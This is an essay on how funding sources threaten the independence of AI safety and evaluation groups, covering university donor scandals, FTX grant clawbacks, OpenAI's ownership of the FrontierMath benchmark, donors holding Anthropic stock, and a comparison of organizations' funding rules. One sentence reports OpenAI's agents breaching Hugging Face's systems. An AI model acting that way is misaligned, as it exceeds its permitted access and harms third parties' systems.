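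The timing was also poor. David Held, an LSE professor, approached Saif Gaddafi about funding in December 2008, after the school had awarded his degree but before the ceremony, according to TheJournal.ie's *London School of Economics accepted £1.5m gift from Gaddafi foundation* (2011). Even if the degree was honestly earned, asking a new graduate for money so soon invites people to suspect a trade. An AI evaluator would raise a similar suspicion by asking a company for a donation weeks after publishing a favorable report on its model. Waiting a year or so before asking would be a simple precaution.

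Fred Halliday, an expert at the school who had studied the Middle East for decades, warned the council against the gift in 2009. openDemocracy's *Fred Halliday was right* (2011) argues that the body of Woolf's report vindicates Halliday, although Woolf did not include this among his conclusions. The article also faults the inquiry for not examining how corporate and government interests together put pressure on universities.

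LSE accepted all of Woolf's recommendations. His terms of reference, reproduced in Wonkhe's *Woolf reports on LSE’s Libyan Links*, had asked him to establish the facts and to set clear guidelines for international donations.

### Donors with a say in appointments

CBS News' *Documents show ties between Kochs and university* reported in 2018 that George Mason University, a public university in Virginia, had given the Charles Koch Foundation a say in hiring and firing professors in exchange for millions of dollars. The money was for the university's Mercatus Center, which does the kind of free-market research the foundation supports. Under agreements from 2007 and 2009, donors chose two of the five members of a committee that selected a professor. Donors also had a role in evaluating professors' work through advisory boards.

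Nearly all of George Mason's agreements included a safeguard that left the final decision on appointments to the university's normal procedures. But the 2009 agreement required the university to return the money if the provost and the committee could not agree on a candidate, so a provost who rejected the committee's choice risked losing the funding for the job. Donors had two of the committee's five votes and needed only one ally to put the provost in that position.

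Ángel Cabrera, the university's president, told the faculty that agreements the university had accepted between 2003 and 2011 fell short of proper academic independence. In an email quoted by FIRE, a free-speech group that discloses its own funding from the Koch foundation, he maintained that the agreements had not given donors control over academic decisions. The Charles Koch Foundation (2018) replied in *An open letter to our current and future university partners* that the agreements were old and inactive and that it had always been committed to academic freedom.

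A university committee then reviewed hundreds of donor agreements. *A Closer Look at GMU's Review of Gift Agreements* (2018), by UnKoch My Campus, a group that campaigns against Koch funding, argues that the review confirmed the critics' concerns, even though its cautious wording suggested nothing "egregious." The group also objects that the committee ignored centers like Mercatus, which is a fair complaint because Mercatus was the source of the scandal.

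Helping to choose a professor, as the Koch foundation did, is a form of industrial selection, which can skew findings even if no researcher changes their views. This evidence does not show that a professor changed a finding to please the foundation.

The public learned about the terms late because the money passed through a private foundation that raises funds for the university. The American Association of University Professors' *George Mason University’s Donor Problem and the Fight for Transparency* explains that Virginia's public-records law does not cover such foundations. Inside Philanthropy's *Not Just Koch Money* reported that students sued for the agreements and lost. The Koch foundation has since published its standard agreement and the *George Mason University Foundation Gift Agreement* (2018), which supports the economics department for seven years. This is an improvement, but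 publication still depends on the donor's goodwill.

In January 2019, Facebook announced a gift of $7.5 million over five years to the Technical University of Munich for an AI ethics research institute, which both sides described as independent. Later that year, the German press reported that Facebook could stop paying at any time and that the university needed Facebook's written consent to replace the institute's director, Christoph Lütge. The institute therefore risked losing about $1.5 million a year if it displeased the company. No outside inquiry like those at MIT and LSE seems to have followed, so nobody has established whether the money changed the institute's work.

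### Respectability and influence call for different rules

The problems in Munich came from what the contract reportedly allowed Facebook to do. A background check would not have caught them, because Facebook was a legal and well-known business. Rules against donor influence therefore have to cover the terms of a gift. They can keep donors out of hiring, commit the money for several years so that the donor cannot withdraw it after an unwelcome result, cap one donor's share of a team's budget, and require the university to publish the agreement.

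Those rules would have done little about the University of Nottingham's gift from British American Tobacco. In December 2000 the university's leaders accepted £3.8 million to set up a center for corporate social responsibility. Critics mainly objected that a cigarette maker was buying an association with responsible business, rather than that it would dictate research. Richard Smith, the editor of the *British Medical Journal*, resigned from a professorship at Nottingham in protest, and a cancer research team left for London. The university kept the money. In 2004 the charity Cancer Research UK and the body that represents British universities agreed on a joint protocol for tobacco funding.

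To keep a donor from gaining respectability through a gift, a university needs rules about who the donor is and what recognition the donor receives. It can refuse the gift, or accept it without naming a building, awarding a title or holding a reception. If it does name something, the agreement should state when the name can be removed. Harvard's school of government, for example, has a building named after Leslie Wexner, a retail magnate who employed Epstein as a financial adviser for decades. Wexner paid $35 million for the naming and denies any part in Epstein's crimes. In June 2026 Harvard rejected a request to remove the name, saying its "legal obligations" prevented it. In November the school's dean asked a working group to find ways to "contextualize" Wexner's connection to Epstein instead, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Weinstein Forms Harvard Kennedy School Working Group to ‘Contextualize’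 Wexner-Epstein Ties* (2026).

For AI evaluators, influence is usually the greater danger, because the likely corporate donors are the companies whose models they test. But a company can also gain respectability from an evaluator by giving a small grant, without trying to influence the work, and mentioning it whenever a legislator asks about safety. An evaluator can limit this by forbidding donors to use its name in advertising or lobbying, and by issuing a public correction if they do.

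Unlike the other rules, anonymity involves a tradeoff between the two harms. It makes it harder for donors to gain respectability, but it also prevents outsiders from checking for donor influence.

### Whether good use redeems tainted money

The phrase "tainted money" became famous in 1905, when American Congregational ministers objected to their church's missionary board accepting $100,000 from the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller. The argument for accepting such money is that refusing it does not undo the wrong, and the donor may spend it on something worse, while a laboratory or mission could do some good with it. Some of the people Ito consulted about Epstein made similar arguments. Nicholas Negroponte, a co-founder of the Media Lab, told Ito, "I would take Berlusconi's money, so why not Jeff," referring to the former Italian prime minister.

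This argument is strongest when the donor gets nothing in return, because any benefit to the donor must also be weighed. Raskin contends that Epstein exploited his Harvard connections to lure victims and repair his reputation. If so, the good his money did would have to outweigh the help he received in harming people, and no research budget could plausibly do that. Accepting a gift can also insult the donor's victims, some of whom may work or study at the university. Braceras and colleagues criticized MIT's managers for worrying about the university's reputation while neglecting this harm.

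A second objection is that the recipient comes to depend on the donor. This is a reason for caution about any large gift, however admirable the donor, but it hardly applies to a small gift that the university could easily do without, even if it comes from a criminal. Critics sometimes raise both objections at once, which makes it difficult to tell what would satisfy them. Accepting less money reduces dependence but does little to answer the objection that the university is honoring the donor.

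How the donor got the money also matters. If Saif Gaddafi's charity passed on bribes, the money arguably wasn't his to give, and spending it well does not settle what LSE owes the people of Libya. AI safety groups faced a similar question about grants from people at the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Universities have handled repayment differently. MIT planned to give $850,000, the full amount of Epstein's donations, to help victims of abuse, according to MIT Technology Review's *Epstein update* (2020). Harvard gave away only the $200,937 it had not yet spent.

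Lessig, a legal scholar who wrote about institutional corruption and a friend of Ito's, argued in a September 2019 essay, *On Joi and MIT*, that a university that accepts money from a criminal should do so only anonymously, because a secret gift cannot clean up the giver's reputation. He still thought MIT had been wrong to take Epstein's money, because the secret might come out, as it did, and the discovery would hurt people who had suffered abuse.

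MIT's experience is strong evidence against the general proposal for anonymous gifts. Epstein advertised his support anyway, and the university could not easily correct him without revealing which gifts were real. When a Reuters reporter asked about him in January 2015, the Media Lab denied the claims in his press releases but did not volunteer that he had made other donations. He also benefited in ways that required no publicity. He visited the campus at least nine times between 2013 and 2017, met its scientists, and could tell his friends about it. According to The Tech's *Epstein’s ties with MIT further revealed in latest DOJ document release* (2026), his 2014 trust named MIT as a possible beneficiary of a scholarship fund in his name. This suggests that he never accepted anonymity as permanent.

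Worse, secrecy prevented scrutiny inside the university. Staff had marked Epstein's gifts as anonymous in the donor database, and the executive committee of MIT's governing board found that this hid their number and amount from all but a few people. In 2016 the committee's chairman, Robert Millard, asked for the files on Epstein because Ito wanted help raising money from Epstein. The fundraising adviser who checked the database found no record of any gifts, so Millard, the person best placed to stop the donations, did not find out about them. The adviser did not learn about them until 2019.

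MIT could have withheld the donor's name from the public while giving its board a complete record, so a defender of Lessig's proposal could say that MIT handled anonymity badly. That would have fixed the internal problem, and it may be acceptable for a gift to fund a swimming pool, but it is not acceptable for an organization that asks the public to trust its findings.

A better rule for an AI safety or evaluation organization is to list every significant donor, without honors, and to refuse gifts from anyone it would be ashamed to list. MIT's managers had nearly all the reasoning for this rule. Morgan advised colleagues in 2017 to assume "that eventually everything becomes public," yet MIT continued to approve anonymous gifts from Epstein.

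### Safeguards that failed repeatedly

At both MIT and LSE, someone who wanted the money pushed for it while the people responsible for checking it knew too little. Ito also had a personal interest, because Epstein put $250,000 into a company connected with him and $1 million into an investment fund he managed. A policy should require anyone who proposes a gift to declare such ties and stay out of the decision.

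Taking gift decisions away from fundraisers is sensible but not sufficient. In 2015 MIT moved responsibility for accepting gifts from its fundraising office to its treasurer's office, apparently because of the conflict of interest. But the treasurer, Ruiz, had helped write the Epstein conditions and continued to approve gifts under them, so the move didn't bring in a fresh opinion. The conditions should have had an expiry date, so that somebody new would have had to defend them.

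Both universities also ignored early warnings. A Media Lab employee warned Ito in March 2013 that Epstein "might not be an individual the Lab should work with," two months before his first gift to the lab. Ethan Zuckerman, a professor there, urged Ito that year to end the relationship. Ito stopped inviting Epstein to campus only after staff complained in late 2017, and the lab finally turned down a donation in February 2019. Like Halliday at LSE, these people could not make anyone respond to their objections. An organization could give objections more force by requiring a board member who did not seek the gift to answer each one in writing.

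Another common weakness was looking only at the named donor. Epstein helped secure Black's gifts to both Harvard and MIT, and George Mason's private foundation kept the terms of its gifts out of public records. A gift form should therefore ask who suggested the gift, who negotiated it and where the money originally came from. This matters for AI safety organizations because much of their money passes through regranting funds and donor platforms.

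Each university chose its own investigator, a weakness familiar from auditing. LSE picked a retired judge and gave him complete discretion, MIT's board hired the law firm Goodwin Procter, and Harvard used its own general counsel's office. The MIT and Harvard inquiries both left gaps that later documents filled. Missing evidence explains those gaps at least as well as leniency toward a client does. Goodwin Procter had warned that it had only limited access to private email accounts, text messages and deleted messages, and it published plenty that embarrassed MIT. Harvard opened a new review in November 2025 and widened it to include donors in February 2026.

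MIT now has a gift acceptance committee and several levels of checks. Its president, Sally Kornbluth, said in February 2026 that it had turned down "significant" gifts over troubling donors or circumstances, according to The Tech's *MIT to “monitor” the release of Epstein files before probe decision* (2026). She also said MIT was not then running a new internal investigation. In June 2025, MIT stopped publishing a yearly list of its research sponsors and what they paid, which a spokesperson described as typical practice. Without a new investigation or a current sponsor list, outsiders largely have to trust that MIT's gift screening has improved.

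Nobody appears to have tested whether these reforms lead to better decisions. A university could start by publishing how many gifts its committee reviews each year, how many it refuses, and why. Researchers could also send several committees disguised versions of the Epstein and Gaddafi offers, with the damaging facts as hard to find as they were at the time, and count how many committees find those facts before accepting.

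## Funding disputes in AI safety: FTX, Epoch AI and donors with AI company shares

Many AI safety groups took money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022, before it went bankrupt that November. A court later sentenced its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, to 25 years in prison for fraud. The groups risked damage to their reputations, and they also faced the possibility that they might have to return the money, because a bankrupt donor's creditors can sue to recover its gifts.

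### What FTX gave

Most of the AI safety money came through the FTX Foundation's Future Fund, which opened in February 2022. By the middle of June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Of these, 76 were for AI, worth about $20 million. The fund gave $5 million to Ought, which was building an AI research assistant, and $1.5 million to Cornell University for a mathematician's work on alignment theory. SecureBio, which now tests AI models, got $1.2 million for biosecurity work, and Longview Philanthropy got $15 million to give to others. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where METR began as a project, got $1.25 million, according to *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI*.

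The fund's favorite method was regranting, in which it gave more than 100 people budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars to recommend grants to projects they knew about. Staff screened the recommendations for possible harm and conflicts of interest, usually within 72 hours. The fund liked regranting partly because it brought in a wider range of viewpoints. But all the money came from the same company, so a group with grants from three regrantors still had only one donor.

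Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and the colleagues who ran the fund with them resigned as FTX collapsed. They warned that the fund would probably be unable to honor many of its promised grants.

### Who returned the money

ARC quickly decided to return its $1.25 million FTX grant. It wrote in *Funding from FTX* that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, even if not legally. ARC set aside the full amount and in 2024 returned it to the bankruptcy estate, less legal and administrative costs. It called the decision particularly straightforward because it had not spent most of the grant and other supporters were happy to fill the gap. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, made ARC a two-year grant of the same size but did not describe it as a replacement.

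Effective Ventures, then the parent charity of several effective altruism projects, had received far more. Its *EV updates* reports that its British and American arms paid the estate $26.8 million, equal to everything they had received from FTX in 2022. The money came from FTX or from donors who had agreed to this use, so the settlement did not use donations meant for particular projects. BERI, a smaller charity that supports research on existential risk, also returned all its FTX funds through a settlement.

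The estate pursued other groups through the courts. In October 2023 it sought a subpoena for information about at least $6.5 million that FTX had sent to the Center for AI Safety, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* records a grant of $5.16 million to the center in November 2022, the month FTX failed. Such grants helped the recipients survive but made the field more dependent on its largest remaining donor.

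Lightcone, which runs the online forum LessWrong, had the hardest time. It had received about $4 million in grants and had spent or committed nearly all of it when FTX failed. Habryka, who leads Lightcone, says it ran out of money in early 2023. Habryka asked Lightcone's two biggest funders for money to repay FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy declined, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave barely enough to cover existing bills. Several lawyers advised Habryka not to answer the FTX estate's messages, which Habryka now thinks was a mistake.

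The estate rejected Lightcone's settlement offer and sued. Lightcone eventually paid $1.7 million with help from Jaan Tallinn, the philanthropist behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and spent about 15 percent of its original FTX funding on legal fees. To recover part of the money he contributed, Tallinn is withholding half of what his funds would otherwise give Lightcone, up to a total of $1.29 million. Lightcone's annual budget fell from $8 million to $3 million.

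Grantees could not rely on the defense that they had spent the money honestly. A 1998 US law protects some charitable donations from creditors, but a commenter who debated the law with Habryka pointed out that it does not apply when the donor meant to defraud creditors. FTX had sent Lightcone the money between March and October 2022, well within the period that a bankruptcy estate can examine. According to *The FTX Bankruptcy Statute of Limitations Has Expired* (Molly, 2025), the deadline for new claims against grantees passed in November 2024, though recipients in some other countries could still face claims under local law.

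By May 2024, most FTX customers were likely to recover 118 percent of their claims, much more than expected, according to Fortune's *FTX customers will get their money back and more* (2024), although they missed most of the rise in the price of bitcoin. Some of the money came from FTX's 2021 investment of $500 million in Anthropic. The estate sold about two-thirds of that stake for $884 million, as Marginal Revolution's *FTX Customers Poised to Recover All Funds Lost in Collapse* (2024) noted. ARC had said it might reconsider returning its grant if customers were unexpectedly repaid in full, but it still returned the money. That seems right, since the customers had carried the risk of FTX's investments without agreeing to it.

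### Reserves and donor checks

When a donor collapses, a grantee can lose future income and also have to return money it has already spent. Suppose a group spends $4 million a year and gets half of it from one new donor, who fails after the first year. The group loses $2 million of next year's income and may also have to return the $2 million it spent. The combined $4 million equals a full year's budget, so a reserve meant only to replace the lost income would cover half of it.

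Few nonprofits can keep a year's budget in the bank, and a donor who wants work done will not like seeing the money sit unused. Limiting a new donor's share of the budget is more practical. If the same group had taken $400,000 from the donor instead of $2 million, the worst case would have cost it $800,000. It could also have spent the new money first on expenses it could cut quickly, such as short contracts, before hiring permanent staff or renovating buildings.

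Better checks on the donor might have helped less. FTX had also fooled professional investors, and a charity's background check would probably not have uncovered a crime that they missed. The law firm Mintz, which Effective Ventures hired to investigate, conducted dozens of interviews and found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known about the fraud. Effective Ventures did not publish the detailed findings, citing confidentiality and legal privilege, so outsiders cannot assess them as they can the report on MIT and Epstein.

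There were other warnings, however. Commenters on the resignation announcement by Beckstead and colleagues discussed a mass departure in 2018 from Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm. One account listed poor financial controls among the reasons, though former employees disputed some of its other details. Lightcone had taken FTX's grants even though its leader had heard from many people that Bankman-Fried was unusually dishonest. These people seemed afraid of retaliation and asked for confidentiality, so their warnings did not spread.

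Lightcone defended itself by saying it accepts money from people it considers immoral if they give it openly and willingly. It had even preferred FTX's money, because it expected more freedom and wanted to leave other donors' money for better uses. This is the argument for tainted money again, which has some force when a donor is merely unpleasant but is much weaker when the donor has a reputation for lying about money, because the money may turn out to belong to someone else.

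One commenter suggested that grantees publish their reservations about a donor when they accept a grant. That would stop the grant from looking like an endorsement and show early whether the donor tolerates criticism. An organization could also name someone outside its fundraising team to take confidential warnings about donors. Effective Ventures has since tightened its donor checks and decided to turn its projects into separate legal entities, which should keep one project's bad donor from endangering the others.

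The harm came from depending on FTX's money and from being associated with its founder. None of these accounts suggests that FTX tried to influence anyone's research.

### Tests that AI companies pay for

The dispute over FrontierMath was about OpenAI's influence on a test of its own models. Epoch AI released the test, a set of several hundred original mathematics problems, in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had helped to write the problems, and the best models of the time solved fewer than 2 percent. On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25 percent. The same day, Epoch updated its paper on FrontierMath to thank OpenAI for its support, which earlier versions had not mentioned.

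OpenAI had commissioned the 300 core problems and owned them. It could see most of the problems and their solutions, and its contract prevented Epoch from disclosing the arrangement until around the time of the o3 announcement. Epoch had told only some of the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and it had not named the company. Carina Hong, then a PhD student at Stanford, reported that six major contributors had not known about OpenAI's privileged access. Most of them were unsure whether they would have taken part if they had known.

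In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors about OpenAI's involvement. He also disclosed that OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train its models on the problems. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, thought OpenAI's score was genuine but said Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own test. Epoch was still finishing a set of 50 problems whose solutions it would keep from OpenAI.

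A set of that size can reveal a badly inflated score. Suppose a company claims that its model solves 25 percent of the problems, but the model solves only five of the 50 that the company has not seen. If the hidden problems are equally hard, a model with a true rate of 25 percent would solve five or fewer less than 1 percent of the time. The set is too small to reveal modest inflation, such as a claim of 25 percent when the true rate is 20 percent.

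Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025 and measured about 10 percent. This result does not show that OpenAI cheated, because the public model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, OpenAI had probably let its model use more computing power, and the two scores came from different selections of problems. There is also no evidence that OpenAI's money led Epoch to write easier problems. But for six weeks, readers could not have known that OpenAI owned the test on which it was about to announce a record score.

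Epoch promised to tell future contributors about funding and access from the start. It now publishes what OpenAI owns and can see. In 2025 it added 50 harder problems, also funded by OpenAI, and withheld the solutions to 20 of them from the company. These are good changes. The most useful rule for other evaluators is to refuse any contract that forbids them to name the payer. A policy that covers only donations would not apply to a contract like Epoch's, because OpenAI was buying a product.

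The Youth AI Safety Institute has two backers from the industry, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. As with free tokens from several companies, having two backers makes the institute less likely to favor one over the other, but it could still be lenient toward both, and both would benefit from lenient standards for children's use of chatbots. The foundation is also closely tied to OpenAI. According to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026), it owns 26 percent of the company, a stake worth about $130 billion, and can appoint the company's board. An organization that writes safety tests with such backers should state whether those backers can see the tests in advance and whether it has promised to publish every result.

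### Donors who own part of an AI company

The OpenAI Foundation's tie to OpenAI is at least obvious from its name. Other donors own shares in AI companies, which gives their grantees indirect exposure to those companies' fortunes. METR refuses AI company money but gets some of its funding on the recommendation of Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* lists Tallinn among Anthropic's earliest investors.

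Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who fund most of Coefficient Giving's grants, were also early investors in Anthropic. They moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). A spokesperson told *The New York Times* about the transfer, but the couple have not named the nonprofit. Their fortune came from Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, also develops frontier AI models. Any Meta shares behind Coefficient's grants therefore create another indirect exposure to AI, which critics focused on Anthropic tend to overlook.

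Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 made these holdings much more important. Its seven founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares. In *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, Sataua (2026) valued their combined holdings at about $99 billion in October, based on the last private price. At the offering price of $83 a share, the pledge alone was worth $112 billion. Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the shares closed at $87.64 on November 23. At that price, the pledge would be worth about $118 billion.

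Canelakes also explains why nobody should budget for this money yet. Anthropic's filing describes the founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not decided on recipients or timing, and they may have to wait up to a year to sell their shares. Most other holders must wait up to 180 days. Many employees put their gifts in donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts with no deadline for paying the money out.

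Gifts from AI company employees are probably the most important for AI safety groups. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation program. They have pledged an estimated $23 billion in shares, and at $95 a share the company would add about $53 billion in matching gifts. One percent of the combined $76 billion would be $760 million, which is more than all the AI safety giving in the funder bulletin for 2025 (about $560 million).

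Anthropic has also put 5 percent of its shares, worth about $74 billion in late November, into a Public Benefit Fund that it wholly owns. The company says much of its AI safety research will continue in-house and names the labor market as one possible use for the fund. An evaluator should treat a grant from this fund as company money because no independent donor is involved.

Most employees will be free to sell or donate their shares from about May 2027, so evaluators have until then to decide which of these gifts they would accept. A rule against donations from AI company staff is a good start, but it should also cover other likely sources: donor-advised funds, foundations that founders set up with company stock, and former staff who still hold shares.

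### What happens to a grantee when the stock falls

Suppose a foundation has 60 percent of its assets in one AI company's shares. If the share price halves and the other assets keep their value, the foundation loses 30 percent of its assets. If it then cuts all its grants in proportion, an evaluator that gets 40 percent of its income from the foundation loses 12 percent of its income.

The foundation may not cut all its programs equally. If AI safety makes up a quarter of its spending and it has promised the rest to global health, the 30 percent cut could eliminate the AI safety program, and the evaluator would lose the full 40 percent of its funding that comes from the foundation. A foundation that bases its budget on the average value of its assets over three years would cut spending by only 10 percent in the first year, and the evaluator would lose 4 percent. An evaluator with such a donor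 should ask how the foundation sets its budget and what it would cut first.

Adding donors makes an evaluator's income safer only if the donors hold different assets. Suppose an evaluator gets 30 percent of its income from each of two donors, who both have 80 percent of their wealth in the same company's shares. If the share price halves, each donor loses 40 percent of their wealth. If they cut their gifts in proportion, the evaluator loses 24 percent of its income, twice the loss from one such donor. Transluce received 32 percent of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees. It would lose 16 percent of its revenue if Anthropic's share price halved and their gifts fell in line with it, however many employees gave, because they hold the same stock.

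Pollard quotes the head of an animal welfare charity as saying that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. But a cap on each donor's share of income does not protect a group whose donors all hold the same asset, such as FTX's tokens or Anthropic's stock. Evaluators should also cap the share of their income that comes from any one source of donor wealth.

In the same example, an evaluator gains little by protecting the share price, and the donor's feelings about the company matter far more. Suppose the evaluator's budget is $5 million and a critical report would lower the price by 2 percent. The foundation with 60 percent of its assets in the stock would lose 1.2 percent of its assets, and the evaluator would lose 0.48 percent of its income, or $24,000. But if the report annoyed the foundation so much that it stopped giving, the evaluator would lose $2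 million.

### Are these evaluators independent?

Bak-Coleman argues that evaluators with such donors are not independent in any way the public should trust. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move among all three. He asks readers to imagine that the companies were BP and Shell, and that a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" funded a group called "Cleaner Futures" to evaluate them, an arrangement in which few people would find a nonprofit in the middle reassuring.

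In September 2026, the *Washington Examiner* published a related criticism. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) objects that organizations warning about AI's harms are backed by Anthropic's allies. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) is more concerned about the money running out, since outside scrutiny of AI companies now depends partly on how highly investors value them. Stan's example is Redwood Research, a nonprofit with a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. OpenAI brought in Redwood to investigate after OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face's systems.

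Some of these criticisms imply that the money makes evaluators' reports too mild, because it leads them to protect AI companies, while others imply that it makes the reports too harsh, because it pays for alarm. An evaluator could show both biases by exaggerating the dangers of AI in general while going easy on Anthropic. Redwood's donors might even prefer a report that was too hard on Anthropic's main competitor. Researchers could check for bias by comparing how evaluators with and without these financial ties judge the same models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. So far the critics have shown only that the ties exist.

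Bak-Coleman expects defenders to reply that some billionaires have moved their shares to charities. This is a good answer to the accusation that Moskovitz and Tuna will get richer if Anthropic does well. It doesn't remove the indirect exposure, because a charity that holds Anthropic shares will have more to give if the price rises. Since the couple have not named the nonprofit that received their shares, outsiders cannot tell whether it has sold them or whether it funds evaluators. The nonprofit could largely solve the problem by selling the shares and buying a broad index fund, though it would give up any future gains on them.

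Another reply is that evaluators have many kinds of donors. METR's public list of funders does not name Coefficient Giving, so criticism of Coefficient's money does not automatically apply to METR. The list includes foundations with no obvious link to AI companies, but also the Survival and Flourishing Fund and pooled funds. Because METR does not list the pooled funds' donors or give any amounts, outsiders cannot tell how much of its income ultimately comes from Anthropic shares.

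Defenders can also point out that donors have no say over findings, though the evidence on whether that is enough is mixed. A staff member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group long worried about AI, wrote in the discussion of FTX that the institute had often publicly criticized Open Philanthropy, by far its largest funder. The staff member did not think this had reduced the institute's chances of further grants.

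Lightcone reports that Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, stopped accepting Open Philanthropy's recommendations to fund it, even though most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety staff still thought LessWrong well worth funding. Lightcone believes the reason was possible damage to Moskovitz's reputation. This is one side's account, and donors are entitled to change their minds, but it suggests that a grantee can lose its funding over a donor's personal concerns even when the experts who assess the grants still approve of its work. An evaluator with such a donor has a reason to avoid embarrassing them, regardless of the grant agreement's terms on editorial control.

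Critics also have funders. Bak-Coleman's study of social media research disclosed a tie to Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI. Such ties are a reason to check the critics' evidence, which in Bak-Coleman's case consists largely of public records, but they are not evidence about whether METR or Redwood is independent.

Funders could settle much of this argument by disclosing what they own. Open Philanthropy required its staff to disclose any gift worth more than $50 that they could not politely refuse, and banned them from trading shares on a restricted list. Staff who investigated grants also had to list their relevant relationships and financial interests at least once a year, and those with serious conflicts might have to withdraw from the decision. The public summary of these rules does not mention the investments of the couple who funded the grants.

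Until funders disclose their holdings voluntarily, an evaluator can ask any donor who supplies more than a tenth of its income how much of their wealth is in each frontier AI company. Donors could answer in bands, such as under 10 percent, 10 to 50 percent, and over 50 percent. The evaluator would publish the answers next to each donor's share of its income. A donor who refused could still give, but only up to a tenth of the evaluator's income.

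## What AI safety and evaluation organizations' funding rules say

PauseAI UK, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, asks anyone giving more than £10,000 whether they have major financial interests in AI, though it exempts broad holdings such as index funds. It shares the answers with its board but does not make them public.

Other AI organizations have different rules, partly because they do different work. METR, Transluce, SecureBio and Apollo Research evaluate models, while the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) researches policy. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) campaigns on AI risk and gives grants to other charities. FLI's *Finances* puts its 2025 spending at $46.2 million, including $26.7 million for these grants.

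In the table, "unsaid" means an organization's public statement does not cover the point. A dash means a fuller policy may cover it. GovAI's entries come from an older statement, written when Effective Ventures still sponsored GovAI.

| Organization | Company money | Gifts from company staff | In-kind support | Government money | Anonymous gifts | Staff shareholdings | Disclosure and recusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
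| METR | Has taken none | Refuses those from frontier companies' staff | Takes free tokens and access | Takes it | – | – | Reduces conflicts where possible, discloses the rest |
| Transluce | Allows it with limits; took none in 2025 | Accepts them and publishes their share of revenue | Accepts and discloses it | – | – | – | Discloses whether a company paid for an evaluation |
| SecureBio | Asks some companies to cover costs | – | – | – | – | – | Discloses funding and other conflicts in public reports |
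| Apollo Research | Charges market rates; takes no other money from companies it evaluates | Unsaid | Unsaid | Unsaid | Unsaid | Recuses staff with a financial interest in the company | Public disclosure unsaid |
| GovAI | Refuses donations | Unsaid | Unsaid | Unsaid | Unsaid | Unsaid | Recuses people with moderate or strong conflicts; public disclosure unsaid |
| Future of Life Institute | Refuses donations from Big Tech and AI developers | – | – | Refuses it | – | – | Names its largest donor; one conflict policy for all directors |
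| PauseAI UK | Unsaid | Accepts them | Unsaid | Unsaid | Accepts them, but checks larger donors | Unsaid | Keeps donors' names private; recusal unsaid |

METR's first entry describes its past practice. Its funding page doesn't promise to refuse company money in future, whereas FLI rules out donations from Big Tech and from any company trying to build artificial general intelligence. If both took money from Anthropic, reporters could accuse FLI of breaking its word but METR only of changing its practice.

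METR's rule on gifts from company staff is firmer. It covers donations made "by or at the direction of" frontier company employees, which should include money an employee sends through a donor-advised fund. As worded, it doesn't cover former employees who still hold shares. METR may also struggle to apply it to the small gifts it receives in batches through every.org.

Transluce accepts staff gifts but rejects any money that would give a funder editorial control or put an area of research off limits. The second condition is useful because a funder can shape findings by influencing which questions are studied. A company that pays Transluce for an evaluation must disclose the payment when it uses the results to satisfy a regulator or its own governance rules. Transluce had done no paid evaluations when it last updated the policy, so that clause is untested. When results are safe to make public,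 SecureBio publishes its own report alongside the company's, so that nobody has to rely on the company's summary.

Apollo Research has published only some details of its internal policy. Under the published recusal rule, an employee with Anthropic shares could still evaluate OpenAI, although a harsh report on OpenAI might help Anthropic. GovAI asks people with moderate or strong conflicts to stay out of a decision, and those with strong conflicts to also keep their opinions to themselves. When GovAI wrote this, the chair of its advisory board, Allan Dafoe, also headed long-term AI strategy and governance at DeepMind. Asking for silence makes sense because a respected chair can settle a discussion without voting.

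FLI refuses all government money, while METR takes some. FLI promotes particular policies, and government funding would lead people to question whose policies they were. METR would have a similar problem if a government that funds it asked it to evaluate that government's AI systems.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) refuses company money but still has a tie to the AI industry through Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic who sits on FLI's five-member board and has donated to it in the past. FLI says Tallinn is subject to the same conflict-of-interest policy as the other directors, and that its largest donor, the programmer Vitalik Buterin, has no role in its decisions.

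### METR's test for conflicts of interest

METR asks staff to judge possible conflicts of interest as a reasonable outsider would, so they can identify ties that no list would include. It has committed to mitigating conflicts where it can and disclosing any remaining conflicts in its reports.

Suppose one METR evaluator shares a flat with an Anthropic engineer, and another has a pension fund with a small holding in Google's parent company. Most readers would worry only about the first. METR could have the first evaluator assess a different company. If nobody else had the right skills, it could keep the evaluator on the project and tell readers about the flatmate.

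METR's staff have to imagine how a conflict looks to an outsider, which is hard because they know their colleagues and probably trust them, while an outsider has no reason to. Moore and colleagues found that paid advisers hardly noticed their own bias, so people who feel unbiased may also underestimate how a conflict looks to others. METR could instead ask real outsiders by giving a hundred readers a report that describes the conflict and another hundred the same report without the description, then comparing how much each group trusted the findings.

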